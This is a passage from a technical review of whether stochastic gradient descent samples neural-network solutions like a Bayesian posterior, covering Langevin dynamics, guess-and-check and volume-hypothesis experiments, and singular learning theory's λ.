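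Next they derive a diffusion coefficient D_ξ = ξ^(2−2λ/d_s), where ξ is the length scale over which they average the landscape. If the friction constant is set to 1, the stationary density in a region of constant D_ξ is proportional to exp(−L_n/D_ξ). Apart from the prior, this is a tempered posterior with n replaced by 1/D_ξ. They offer this result as an explanation for why SGD resembled Bayesian sampling in experiments by Mingard and colleagues.

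The derivation assumes a constant D_ξ, which requires a constant λ, so it only covers weights inside a region with a single λ. The basin-volume claim is about regions with different values of λ, and comparing them would require the stationary density across their boundaries.

Their argument for removing the noise's dependence on direction also has a gap. They assume the noise is proportional to the Hessian times η/b, and prove that a small enough η or a large enough b brings it arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity. This is true only because all the noise shrinks towards zero. The noise in a direction of curvature 100 is still a hundred times as strong as in a direction of curvature 1, and this ratio gives SGD's distribution the wrong shape in the quadratic example.

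They tested the posterior result on the two-moons task, in which a network separates two interlocking crescents of points. They trained 500 copies of a network with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units from different random starts, discarded the runs that did not converge, and grouped the solutions into clusters. They used SGLD to estimate each cluster's posterior mass. One cluster had a larger share of the SGD solutions than of the posterior mass. After tempering, the KL divergence between the two distributions over clusters was only 0.009.

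That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose the scale, ξ = 0.5, by checking which values made a KL divergence of this kind small. They also started SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest λ̂, so the sampler describes the posterior near solutions SGD had already found and could easily miss mass elsewhere. Their claim that a smaller λ means faster diffusion also depends on ξ. It holds in their formula when ξ is above 1 and d_s is fixed, but at ξ = 0.5 the formula gives the opposite.

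Hennick and De Baerdemacker state several limits of their theory. It assumes large batches and an approximate steady state, and it does not account for Adam. If the weights keep even a small steady drift, their equation has no stationary distribution in an unbounded space. In their ICLR 2026 abstract, they restrict the claim to "vanilla SGD" and add "(if it exists)" after mentioning the steady state.

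### Movement along a connected set of solutions

A large network often has a connected set of weights with zero training loss, and noise can move SGD along it. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies this movement without assuming a stationary state. It analyzes Langevin dynamics with density exp(−βV) as β grows, where V is now the loss and β is the inverse of the learning rate.

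His main example is V = x₁^(2k₁)x₂^(2k₂). With k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, this is x₁⁴x₂², which is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, V grows quadratically with distance from the x₁-axis, where λ = 1/2, and quartically with distance from the x₂-axis, where λ = 1/4.

Suppose the process starts on the x₁-axis. Noise makes x₂ fluctuate rapidly around zero, within a channel whose width is proportional to 1/(x₁²√β). The channel widens towards the origin, and there are more ways to wander into the wide part than the narrow part. Averaging over the fast fluctuations gives a drift of −2/x₁ along the axis, even though the loss is zero everywhere on it. The drift grows without limit near the origin, so the process reaches the origin.

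Along the x₂-axis the channel also widens towards the origin, but more slowly, and the drift is only −1/(2x₂). Larsson describes both movements as Bessel processes, a family indexed by a dimension that measures how strongly a process is pulled towards zero. The dimension is 1 − k₁/k₂ = −1 on the x₁-axis and 1 − k₂/k₁ = 1/2 on the x₂-axis. A process with dimension zero or below stays at the origin once it arrives, while one with a dimension between 0 and 1 reaches the origin and leaves again. So from the origin, the process cannot move back out along the x₁-axis but can move along the x₂-axis. It passes from the part of the zero set with λ = 1/2 to the part with λ = 1/4, and stays there.

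From x₁ = 1, the process takes half a unit of time on average to reach the origin, or 0.5/η² steps with noise scaled as in Larsson's equation. That is 5,000 steps at η = 0.01. The process stays trapped only in the limit of small η. Suppose walls confine it to the square from −1 to 1. At η = 0.01, it then spends about 1.9 times as long, in the long run, on the outer halves of the axis with λ = 1/4 as on those of the other axis. At η = 0.0001, it spends 6 times as long. At ordinary learning rates, the process spends more time on the more degenerate part but keeps returning to the less degenerate one.

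Larsson's general theorem divides the zero set into parts according to λ and the multiplicity m, and assigns each part a candidate process. Within the region studied, the process can leave its part only by reaching a more singular one. This is the closest result so far to a dynamical version of SLT, because it derives a tendency to move towards low λ from the dynamics.

The theorem requires isotropic noise and an analytic loss, and Larsson says that his methods do not immediately extend to noise with covariance equal to the Hessian. The theorem also assumes that the process starts on the zero set, so it does not cover how training gets there. It uses the loss on a fixed training set as the learning rate goes to zero, whereas Watanabe's theorems concern the population loss as n grows. Larsson does not prove that Langevin dynamics converges to the candidate process, or that the processes on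 different parts join into a single process.

### Choice between separated basins

Larsson's process can reach only the solutions connected to its starting point by a path of zero loss. If a barrier of higher loss separates two basins, SGD must cross it before the basins' posterior masses can affect where it ends up. Mandt and colleagues note that escape times typically grow exponentially with the height of the barrier. At a temperature of 0.001, in the same units as the loss, a barrier of 0.1 multiplies the escape time by e^100, or about 10⁴³.

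*An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) derives how λ and m affect the escape time under Langevin dynamics when the way out is an ordinary saddle, the lowest point on the ridge between two basins. The escape time is the posterior weight of the well divided by the flow over the saddle, and at temperature T that weight contains a factor T^λ. If two equally deep wells lie behind the same saddle, escape from the one whose λ is lower by 2 takes a million times longer at T = 0.001, ignoring constant factors. More degenerate solutions therefore persist longer. But raising the barrier by 0.014 has the same effect, and the height of the barrier can't be inferred from λ.

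When escaping a basin takes longer than training, how often SGD ends up in each basin depends on where initialisation and early training put the weights. Suppose a quartic and a quadratic well have equal depth, and random initialisation is equally likely to lead downhill into either. SGD will end up in each well in half of the runs, but with the constants from the earlier example, the posterior odds at a hundred million examples are 100 to 1 in favour of the quartic well.

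*What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024) handles more general noise, using the mathematics of rare events to calculate how likely SGD is to be near each critical point. It does not assume that SGD is a Bayesian sampler, but its result still describes long-run behavior. Smith and Le mention evidence from Keskar and colleagues that noise helps most at the start of training. Mandt and colleagues say that their assumptions often fail in that phase, and that general claims about it are hard to make. If SGD settles into a basin that early, a stationary distribution cannot explain which basin it reaches, whether or not that distribution matches the posterior.

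## In experiments, do randomly drawn networks that fit the data behave like SGD-trained ones?

Since theory does not settle whether SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner, several groups have compared the two experimentally. One method, called guess-and-check, draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. If SGD finds solutions in proportion to their volume, the networks it trains should make the same predictions as the randomly drawn ones, with the same frequencies.

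### What the comparison measures

In these experiments, two networks count as computing the same function f if they give the same labels to a fixed set of test inputs. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights compute f. Guess-and-check on a training set S then finds f with probability

P_B(f|S) = P(f)/P(S)

if f fits S, and never otherwise. P(S) is the combined probability of all functions that fit. This is a Bayesian posterior with a likelihood of 1 for weights that get every training label right and 0 for all others. The quantity to compare it with is P_SGD(f|S), the share of SGD runs that end at f.

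P_B adds up all the weight settings that compute f, wherever they lie in weight space. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, point out that functions that generalise well could dominate this total even if each of their minima is small, as long as they have enough minima. Scherlis and Belrose estimate a different quantity, the local volume around a single trained network.

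P_B also does not measure λ. A network that classifies every training example correctly with some margin still does so after small changes to its weights. The weights that fit the data therefore fill a region of positive volume, which does not shrink towards zero as the volumes in Watanabe's law do. The size of this region varies between functions, and the free energy formula puts such differences in its constant term. A match between P_B and P_SGD would support the step from Bayesian learning to SGD, but it would not show that λ determines which function is learned.

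### Mingard and colleagues' comparison

The best-known experiments are by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They used fully connected networks, convolutional networks (which scan an image with small filters) and an LSTM (which reads text in sequence). Each task was to sort data into two classes. The data were handwritten digits from MNIST (odd or even), clothing photographs from Fashion-MNIST (two groups), film reviews (positive or negative) and a small set of ionosphere measurements. Most image experiments used 10,000 training images and 100 test images. In each experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks and counted how often the networks produced each labelling of the test set.

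Guess-and-check is impractical with 10,000 training images, so Mingard and colleagues approximated the Bayesian side. A very wide random network behaves approximately like a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The covariances depend on the architecture and the inputs, and the approximation becomes exact in the limit of infinite width. They used it to calculate a posterior over the test outputs without drawing any weights. For networks trained with squared error, they sampled outputs from this posterior and turned them into labels. Cross-entropy required a further approximation, which they consider less accurate.

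There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label 100 test images, and only about 167,000 of them contain three errors or fewer. In the main experiment, on digits with squared error, SGD and the Gaussian process had 913 labellings in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. For the most common labellings, the probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

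The agreement is impressive, but it isn't 913 separate confirmations. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so the probability of a whole labelling is close to a product of 100 single-image probabilities. Most of the match could therefore come from SGD and the Gaussian process tending to misclassify the same few images, which is still informative but much simpler than agreement over 10³⁰ functions. Mingard and colleagues also could not measure P_SGD for functions with high error, because SGD practically never finds them, and they only conjecture that the match continues there.

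Training normally stopped after the first pass through the data with no training errors, long before any stationary distribution could form. Mingard and colleagues instead argue heuristically that if the volumes of different functions vary by many orders of magnitude, the sets of starting points from which SGD reaches those functions probably vary in size similarly. Results were similar when they trained with Adagrad, a variant of SGD, for 64 more passes after the error reached zero.

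The heuristic predicts a worse match when volumes are less unequal, and the match did worsen when 20% of the training labels were randomised. The labellings found by both methods still made up 99.3% of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3% of the optimiser's. The average test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. This matters for SLT because two solutions that compete in a real network may differ much less in posterior mass than a good digit classifier and a terrible one.

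### Differences that the posterior cannot explain

Mingard and colleagues call their result first-order and describe several second-order differences. With the Adam optimiser and cross-entropy loss, the average error more than doubled, from 1.13% at a batch size of 32 to 2.67% at 512, which is not a small difference in practice. Quadrupling the learning rate at batch size 512 reduced the error to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches improved the results. The Bayesian posterior in this comparison does not depend on batch size or learning rate, so it cannot explain these effects.

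The Gaussian process has no weights, so it cannot show whether a function's posterior mass lies in one basin or many, or how degenerate those basins are. It also corresponds to an infinitely wide network that does not learn new internal features from the data, whereas trained networks of ordinary width do. Peleg and Hein (2024) object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the approximation therefore does not apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues used wide layers for this reason, with 1,024 units in the fully connected networks. They cite earlier evidence that the approximation is accurate for P(f) at finite width, but also work by Wenzel and colleagues, who sampled the weights of finite Bayesian networks and found larger differences from SGD.

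Joar Skalse, a co-author, relies on these experiments in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* to set aside the difference between SGD and Bayesian sampling. He adds that changing the optimiser usually affects generalisation much less than changing the architecture.

In the comments, Murfet replied that he probably saw a bigger gap between Bayesian learning and SGD than Skalse did. Vaintrob thought the distinction "much more important than many people realize". His example was modular addition, where networks sometimes memorise the training data even though a generalising solution is available. He believes explaining this requires treating SGD and Bayesian sampling as very different processes. Skalse answered that memorising solutions also have some posterior mass, so SGD should sometimes find them, and asked whether it finds them much more often than the posterior predicts.

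How often a Bayesian learner would memorise depends on the difference in free energy between the memorising and generalising solutions. If the memorising solution's free energy is higher by 3 nats, the learner would memorise in about 5% of runs. If it is higher by 20 nats, the learner would memorise in about one run in 500 million, and even one memorising network in a thousand SGD runs would be strong evidence against Skalse's claim. The digit experiments cannot provide this test because they do not involve two such distinct types of solution.

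### Guess-and-check on a few images

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) avoided the Gaussian process by running guess-and-check on real networks. They argued that implicit regularisation, the tendency of training to find solutions that generalise, does not depend strongly on the optimiser. Their explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that solutions that generalise well fill much more of the zero-error region of weight space than those that generalise badly.

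Guess-and-check needs many more tries as the training set grows. With two classes, a function that labels at random fits 16 examples about once in 65,000 tries and 32 examples about once in four billion. With ten classes and 30 examples, the odds are one in 10³⁰. Chiang and colleagues therefore worked mostly with very few examples. They reported test accuracy comparable to SGD's for guess-and-check and for Pattern Search, which adjusts the weights by trial and error without calculating gradients. The slides for *Loss Landscapes are all you need* include ten-class runs with 100 to 1,000 training examples, but these compare SGD with Pattern Search and a greedy random search. Both searches gradually change one set of weights, so they could have biases of their own and do not directly measure volume.

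Peleg and Hein repeated the guess-and-check comparison with 2,000 networks, each fitted to 16 images to tell handwritten 0s from 7s. When they drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guess-and-check 82.8%. When they started SGD with the usual smaller weights, its accuracy rose to 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess-and-check hardly changed.

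The scale of the weights matters to SGD because large weights produce large outputs. In a layer where each unit has 400 inputs, weights between −1 and 1 magnify the signal about eightfold, and the effect multiplies across layers. Once the correct class's output exceeds the other's by 20 on an example, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is only about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so SGD nearly stops once it fits the data. Weight scale does not affect guess-and-check, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without biases does not change which class has the higher output. The apparent agreement came from comparing random networks with SGD runs that had barely started to improve on them.

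Chance accuracy on this task is 50%. Random networks that fit 16 images reach about 83%, so the architecture provides much of the bias toward good solutions even in this unfavourable test. SGD removes most of the remaining error. Peleg and Hein also ran SGD on networks found by guess-and-check, which already had zero training error, and test accuracy improved in almost every case.

That last result also shows how guess-and-check differs from the posterior in SLT. Guess-and-check treats all weights with zero training error alike, but the likelihood in SLT's posterior keeps rising as cross-entropy falls, even after all the labels are correct. If two networks both fit the 16 images, one with an average loss of 0.5 and the other with 0.05, the second network's likelihood is higher by a factor of e^(16 × 0.45), or about 1,300. A Bayesian learner with that likelihood would therefore also prefer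 solutions with larger margins. Peleg and Hein's results count against the volume hypothesis as Chiang and colleagues tested it, but they don't show that SGD departs from the posterior in Watanabe's theorems. Similarly, the closest matches in Mingard and colleagues' experiments came from a posterior for squared error, which depends on how close the outputs are to +1 or −1 and not only on their sign.

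### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks, using MNIST digits and small CIFAR-10 photographs, with at most 32 training images. Wider networks trained by SGD generalised better, but width barely changed the accuracy of guess-and-check or the chance that a random network fits the data. They conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD, which finds solutions with larger margins as networks get wider.

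Chiang and colleagues reported that guess-and-check improves with width, but they compared networks with similar values of a loss normalised by the sizes of the weight matrices. The relation between those sizes and the network's function changes with width. Peleg and Hein show that the trend reverses when the loss is normalised by how sharply the output responds to the input. They therefore base their conclusions on test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

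Depth had a different effect. Guess-and-check got worse as Peleg and Hein added layers, while SGD got worse or stayed level. Random deep networks were also less likely to fit the data. Peleg and Hein attribute the decline to the architecture, since both methods follow a similar trend, but they do not claim that depth hurts when data are plentiful.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove results of this kind for a simpler problem. The task is to recover an unknown matrix W* from n measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. W* has low rank, meaning its rows are combinations of only a few patterns. The estimate W is a product of d weight matrices with inner width k, sometimes with a nonlinear function between them. Generalisation means predicting measurements independent of those in the training data.

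Their first theorem is that, as k grows, guess-and-check ends up no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. With a Gaussian prior, the gap between the two methods' probabilities of generalising well shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. The proof shows that the entries of W approach independent Gaussian variables. For such a matrix, measurements in orthogonal directions are independent, so fitting the training measurements gives no information about the others. Gradient descent can do better. An earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues guarantees that it generalises well with two linear layers under a standard condition on the measurements.

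This proves that gradient descent can beat random sampling, but the two methods draw their initial weights from different distributions. The theorem for gradient descent requires the variance of the initial weights to be at most of order k^(−27/2), while the theorem for guess-and-check keeps the basic scale of the prior fixed as k grows. A prior that allowed only such tiny weights would itself favour low-rank products. Alexander and colleagues also keep the training-loss threshold for a fit fixed as the width grows. They note that their result does not rule out good generalisation at every width if the threshold is small enough.

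Watanabe's volume law takes the limits in the opposite order, with the width fixed and the threshold going to zero. In this case, both orders lead to the same conclusion about wide networks. If the data determine every entry of a 5 × 5 matrix, the exact formula for two-layer linear networks of width 5 gives λ = 10.5 for a rank-one target and 12.5 for a full-rank target. From width 10 upwards, λ is 12.5 for every rank. So degeneracy gives simple solutions an advantage at width 5 but not at width 10 or above.

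The second theorem, on depth, assumes linear layers, a rank-one target and a prior that keeps the size of the layers' product fixed. Under these assumptions, the probability that guess-and-check fits the data but generalises badly falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the depth. A product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one, like the target. Fifteen measurements of a 5 × 5 matrix leave 10 of its 25 degrees of freedom undetermined, but a rank-one matrix of that size has only nine in total.

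Experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements agreed with both theorems. Guess-and-check got worse with width and better with depth, up to ten layers. The trends also held for leaky ReLU, which the theorems do not cover. Gradient descent performed worse with leaky ReLU than with linear layers, however. With ordinary ReLU, guess-and-check needed too many draws to be feasible.

Mingard and colleagues' infinitely wide networks generalise well, which seems to contradict the width theorem, but the two results concern different kinds of input. In the matrix problem, each column of W is the network's output for a separate input, and these inputs are all orthogonal. With the functions the theorem covers, the outputs for such inputs become independent. Two pictures of the same digit are not orthogonal, and a wide random network tends to give them similar outputs, so fitting one is informative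 about the other.

### Larger training sets

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) propose in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the amount of data explains the conflicting results. Peleg and Hein used up to 32 examples and found that SGD-trained networks did much better than randomly drawn ones. Yang and colleagues, who estimated volumes by simulating the weights as moving particles, used much more data. In many of their models, the most common accuracy among low-loss networks was similar to or better than SGD's. Pakman and colleagues studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from the ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

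They used convolutional networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. The base and deeper networks have about 76,000 weights and the wider one about 152,000. Volume then means the number of weight settings, g(A, Q), that give A correct answers on the training set and Q on the test set. Counting them directly is impossible, so Pakman and colleagues used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics:

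1. Flip a few weights at random and find the new training and test accuracies, A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimate of g. This steers the walk towards rarer combinations.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current combination by a factor above 1, which discourages further visits.
4. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, reduce the factor towards 1 and continue.

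If the estimate of g were exact, the walk would spend equal time at every combination, so roughly equal visit counts are a sign that the estimate is close. Several walks ran in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy and exchanged networks. The longest run took 645 hours.

At perfect training accuracy, g peaks at the test accuracy that guess-and-check would most likely reach. Pakman and colleagues compared this accuracy with that of networks trained by BinaryConnect, a version of gradient learning for binary weights. The table gives SGD's lead over random sampling, in percentage points of test accuracy.

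| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

SGD's lead falls sharply between 30 and 300 images in every row. Between 300 and 600 images, it falls in three rows and rises slightly in the other three, though SGD's accuracy often varies by several points between runs. Gradient descent on the full training set usually has a larger lead than SGD. On MNIST with the base network, its lead falls from 30.2 points to 13.5.

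A lead in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy, so error rates are worth comparing too. For the base network on MNIST, random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. Three networks and two forms of gradient descent give six comparisons per dataset. From 30 to 600 training images, the ratio of errors falls in all six on Fashion-MNIST but rises in five of the six on MNIST. The claim that gradient descent loses its advantage with more data therefore depends partly on how one measures the advantage.

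Pakman and colleagues also found that the peak of g narrows as data increase, so random solutions differ less from one another in test accuracy. Extra data rule out many of the poor solutions, whatever the optimiser. But SGD may still end up consistently to one side of the peak, as it did here with 600 images.

### How far the results agree

The studies disagree about depth. It harms random sampling in Peleg and Hein's small classifiers but helps it in Alexander and colleagues' matrix problem. In Pakman and colleagues' binary networks, the deeper model does better than the base model in three of six cases and worse in the rest. A plausible reason is that depth changes which functions random networks tend to compute, which helps only if the target resembles those functions. Alexander and colleagues chose a rank-one target, which suits the low-rank products of deep linear networks.

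The results also differ on width. For random sampling, greater width makes no difference in Peleg and Hein's experiments, hurts in the matrix problem, and helps slightly in five of the six binary-network cases. Alexander and colleagues' theorem keeps the data fixed while the width grows, so dataset size cannot be the only factor.

Dataset size is still a reasonable explanation for part of the conflict. The trend in the binary networks supports it, and Mingard and colleagues found that SGD matched the Bayesian probabilities much more closely as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images. With 10,000 images, their Gaussian process was slightly more accurate than SGD. But no study has used the same network and the same way of measuring volume from 16 examples to 10,000. The small experiments use exact sampling, the middle ones use binary weights and the large ones use an infinite-width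 approximation, so the method changes along with the amount of data.

Binary weights also can't change by small amounts, so binary networks have neither a λ nor a basin in the usual sense. Pakman and colleagues say they aimed to isolate basic geometric effects, not to model large-scale training. Guess-and-check with real-valued weights allows small changes, but it is limited to a few dozen examples, where there is little reason to expect the large-sample formula to hold. Neither method is easy to apply to language models, which rarely reach zero training error. Hennick and De Baerdemacker's comparison with a tempered posterior is closer to what SLT describes because it uses the loss and continuous weights, but it covers only one small network.

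## What do volume measurements around trained networks show about how they were selected?

Guess-and-check and the Gaussian process measure how common a function is across all of weight space. Another approach measures the low-loss region around a network that SGD has found, using either the region's volume or λ̂. This works on networks far too large for guess-and-check. But a large volume or a low λ̂ doesn't show that SGD selected the solution because of its degeneracy. Other solutions with equal loss might be just as degenerate, or SGD might favour some other property, such as small weights, that usually comes with a large volume.

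In an appendix to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose separate volume from the other influences on training. Let A and B be two regions with equally low training loss. Let μ(A) be the probability that randomly initialised weights fall in A, and P(A) the probability that training ends there. Then

P(A)/P(B) = [μ(A)/μ(B)] × [f(A)/f(B)],

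where f is the average factor by which training raises the probability density in a region. If training sampled from the Bayesian posterior, f would depend only on the loss, so the second ratio would be 1.

Suppose region A has ten billion times the volume of region B, and SGD ends in A in nine runs out of ten and in B in the other. SGD then reaches A nine times as often as B, but relative to volume it favours B by about a billion to one. Someone who measured only the volume around SGD's usual solution would find it large and might wrongly conclude that SGD samples regions in proportion to their volume. Testing this requires the volumes of both regions and how often SGD reaches each. Pakman and colleagues' counts for binary networks come close, but they group networks by accuracy rather than by basin.

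### Local volume along random lines

Scherlis and Belrose define a network's local volume by how its outputs change. Starting from the trained weights, they pick a random direction and search for the distance r at which the network's outputs differ from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. They repeat this for many directions, usually between 100 and 3,000. In a network with N weights, the volume is proportional to the average of r^N. Some directions never change the outputs, for example because a pixel is always blank, so the volume can be infinite. They therefore weight the points along each direction by the Gaussian distribution used to initialise the network, which turns the volume into a probability.

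The power N makes the estimate very sensitive to the longest lines. In a network with 3.4 million weights, a line that is 1% longer than another counts about 10^14,700 times as much. Random directions also tend to miss the long axes of a region. If a region has 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half, its volume equals that of a ball of radius 10. But a typical random line is only about 1.4 long, so the estimate is too small by a factor of roughly 10^850.

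To reduce this error, Scherlis and Belrose sample flat directions more often, using statistics that the Adam optimiser already keeps, and then correct for the uneven sampling. The result is still best read as a lower bound, because the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of k is at most 1/k, while underestimates can be enormous. This makes networks hard to compare, since the one with the higher lower bound may not have the larger volume.

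"Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random" estimates that the chance of randomly drawing a network equivalent to Pythia 31M, a small language model, is about one in 10^360,000,000. The paper mainly compares two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights. One was trained normally, and the other was "poisoned" by adding a term to the loss that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. Both fit the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network generalises worse. It also had the smaller local volume at the end of training, with or without the paper's improved sampling method. This difference appeared even when volume was measured on clean training images, where the two networks behave almost identically.

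For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on the validation images and the poison set also diverged strongly. Local volume also tends to shrink as networks learn, so comparing networks at different stages of learning can be misleading.

This result fits the volume hypothesis, since SGD finds the larger region by default and reaches the smaller one only with an extra loss term. But the ordinary loss does not reward wrong answers on the poison set, and many theories of training would therefore predict the same outcome. Scherlis and Belrose describe their results as "broadly consistent" with the hypothesis and say that testing any specific version of it needs more research.

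Their measurements don't show a role for λ either. When they varied the KL cutoff ε, the estimated volume grew roughly like ε^(N/2), as it would around a nondegenerate minimum. They suggest this is because they used KL divergence in place of training loss, or because the Gaussian limits the flat directions. Sampling along lines may be another reason. In Murfet's example with ten weights and a loss made of eight squares, almost every random line has some component in the eight curved directions, so its length within the cutoff grows like √ε. A finite sample of such lines gives an exponent of 5, although λ is 4.

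### Proportionality within a basin and between basins

Scherlis and Belrose think real networks probably do not sample from the posterior, both because of the mixing time this would require and because of how weights are distributed inside a single basin. Under gradient descent without noise, the spread of the weights in a direction of curvature h shrinks in proportion to e^(−ht), where t is training time. If the spread is initially equal in two directions with curvatures 1 and 100, by t = 0.1 it is about 20,000 times as large in the flatter direction, compared with only 10 times as large in the posterior. Isotropic noise would eventually correct this, but SGD's noise is not isotropic.

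They therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that the total probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior volume of the neighbourhood that contains it. This applies only between basins, so it doesn't matter how SGD distributes weights inside each one.

The meaning of this hypothesis depends on what counts as the neighbourhood. If it includes every starting point from which training flows to the region, the hypothesis is true by definition for noise-free gradient descent that starts from the prior. If it includes only weights that already have low loss, the hypothesis predicts that regions with more low-loss volume attract proportionally more starting points. The quartic and quadratic wells discussed earlier violate this prediction when equal numbers of starting points lead to each. Local volume alone can't test the prediction, because it measures only the neighbourhood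 of the trained network. Scherlis and Belrose suggest also estimating the volume of initial weights that lead to the same trained behaviour, which would give almost exactly the probability that SGD produces that behaviour.

### Solutions found with more data

Fan, Sandlund and Ko used a more natural set of alternatives in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. They trained networks on different amounts of data and compared them all on the smallest dataset. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits also fits any 60 of them, so it is a possible solution to the 60-image problem, although training on 60 images never produces anything like it. Its test accuracy is 97.7%, against 67.5% for a network trained on 60 images.

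Fan and colleagues defined a basin as the region where the training loss is below 0.1 and measured its size along 500 random directions. When they computed the loss on only 60 images, the network trained on those images had a much larger basin than the one trained on the full dataset. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 photographs. As the amount of data increases, the large basins of solutions that generalise poorly shrink faster than the others, until a basin that was previously small becomes the largest. Large volume therefore helps to predict which solution training finds, but doesn't guarantee good generalisation.

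This comparison is more informative than the poisoning experiments because the alternatives are networks that people would want SGD to find. However, it does not control for starting loss. A network also trained on other images may not fit the original 60 as closely. If its loss on them is 0.05 instead of 0, then with the same curvature it reaches the threshold of 0.1 after a 29% shorter distance, and its volume is far smaller because volume scales with the Nth power of distance. Fan and colleagues report that their results are generally robust to the choice of threshold, so starting loss is less likely to explain the largest differences in volume.

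The pattern broke down on two other tasks, modular arithmetic and classifying points on a spiral called a swiss roll. The solutions that training found there sometimes had smaller basins than solutions from larger datasets, though the differences were comparable to the variation between random seeds. Fan and colleagues reply that small basins could still dominate if there are enough of them. A million basins, each a thousandth the size of another basin, would together have a thousand times its volume. This reply is reasonable, but it means that measuring individual basins can't refute the volume hypothesis unless someone also counts them.

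Modular arithmetic raises another problem. When Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 epochs (passes through the data), training loss barely changed and test accuracy rose sharply, but the volume shrank steadily. They consider this consistent with the volume hypothesis because larger basins are easier to find, so training should find them first. But if SGD sampled solutions of equal loss in proportion to their volume, continued training should not move consistently towards smaller regions. Either the number of basins also matters, or local volume poorly predicts which solutions SGD reaches later in training.

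Straight lines from the centre of a region measure only the part they reach before first leaving it, so they underestimate the volume of any region that bends. For example, the loss (ab − 1)² is zero along a curve on which a can grow without limit as b shrinks. With a loss threshold of 0.01, a straight line that follows the curve's direction at a = b = 1 leaves the low-loss region when a reaches about 1.32, but the region continues past a = 100. Networks with many layers also multiply weights together, so this method tends to miss the connected sets of solutions that make these networks singular.

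Fan and colleagues argue that large differences in volume can survive these errors. This is plausible for image classifiers, where even the average and the shortest distances gave the same ranking. The argument is less reassuring for the tasks where the differences were small.

### SGD and the posterior in an 18-parameter network

Chen and colleagues compared SGD with the posterior in a small network whose solutions are polygons, where they knew the loss and λ of several competing solutions. The posterior moves from the pentagon to the hexagon when the number of examples reaches 600 to 700. To see whether SGD makes similar moves during training, they trained on 1,000 examples, starting some runs near a square and another 400 at samples from the posterior for 100 examples.

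The runs paused at loss values that matched known polygons, then dropped suddenly to lower ones, and λ̂ generally rose as the loss fell. Chen and colleagues list eight transitions. Six are between variants of the square that differ in their biases, one goes from a square to a pentagon, and one goes from a pentagon to a variant with a positive bias. None goes from the pentagon to the hexagon, though they note that this transition might still occur with a low probability per step.

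The missing transition matters because the hexagon has the lower free energy at 1,000 examples. The formula that predicted the posterior's transition gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 in favour of the hexagon over the pentagon. The difference between SGD and the posterior is even clearer in the last transition in their list, where SGD moved from the pentagon to a variant with a positive bias. That variant has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.06180, while the hexagon has the same λ and a loss of 0.04819. Ignoring constants, the posterior odds at 1,000 examples are about 800,000 to 1 in favour of the hexagon over the variant.

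The path between the solutions might explain this choice, though neither λ nor the loss does. The network can reach the variant by changing only one unused bias, whereas reaching the hexagon requires growing a sixth arrow and narrowing the angles between the others from 72° to 60°. Chen and colleagues say that distance or a barrier of high loss can prevent SGD from following a transition of the posterior.

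They instead propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, under which, whenever SGD moves between two solutions, the posterior makes the same move at some number of examples. Their analysis supports this for six of the eight transitions and is inconclusive for the other two. The hypothesis is fairly weak, since the number of examples need not match the size of the training set. If a move lowers the loss and raises λ, the leading terms of the free energy formula always give some sample size at which the posterior would make the same move. SGD tends to lower the loss anyway, so the evidence depends mostly on whether λ also rises. That would also happen if SGD simply learned easy patterns before difficult ones.

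### λ̂ during training

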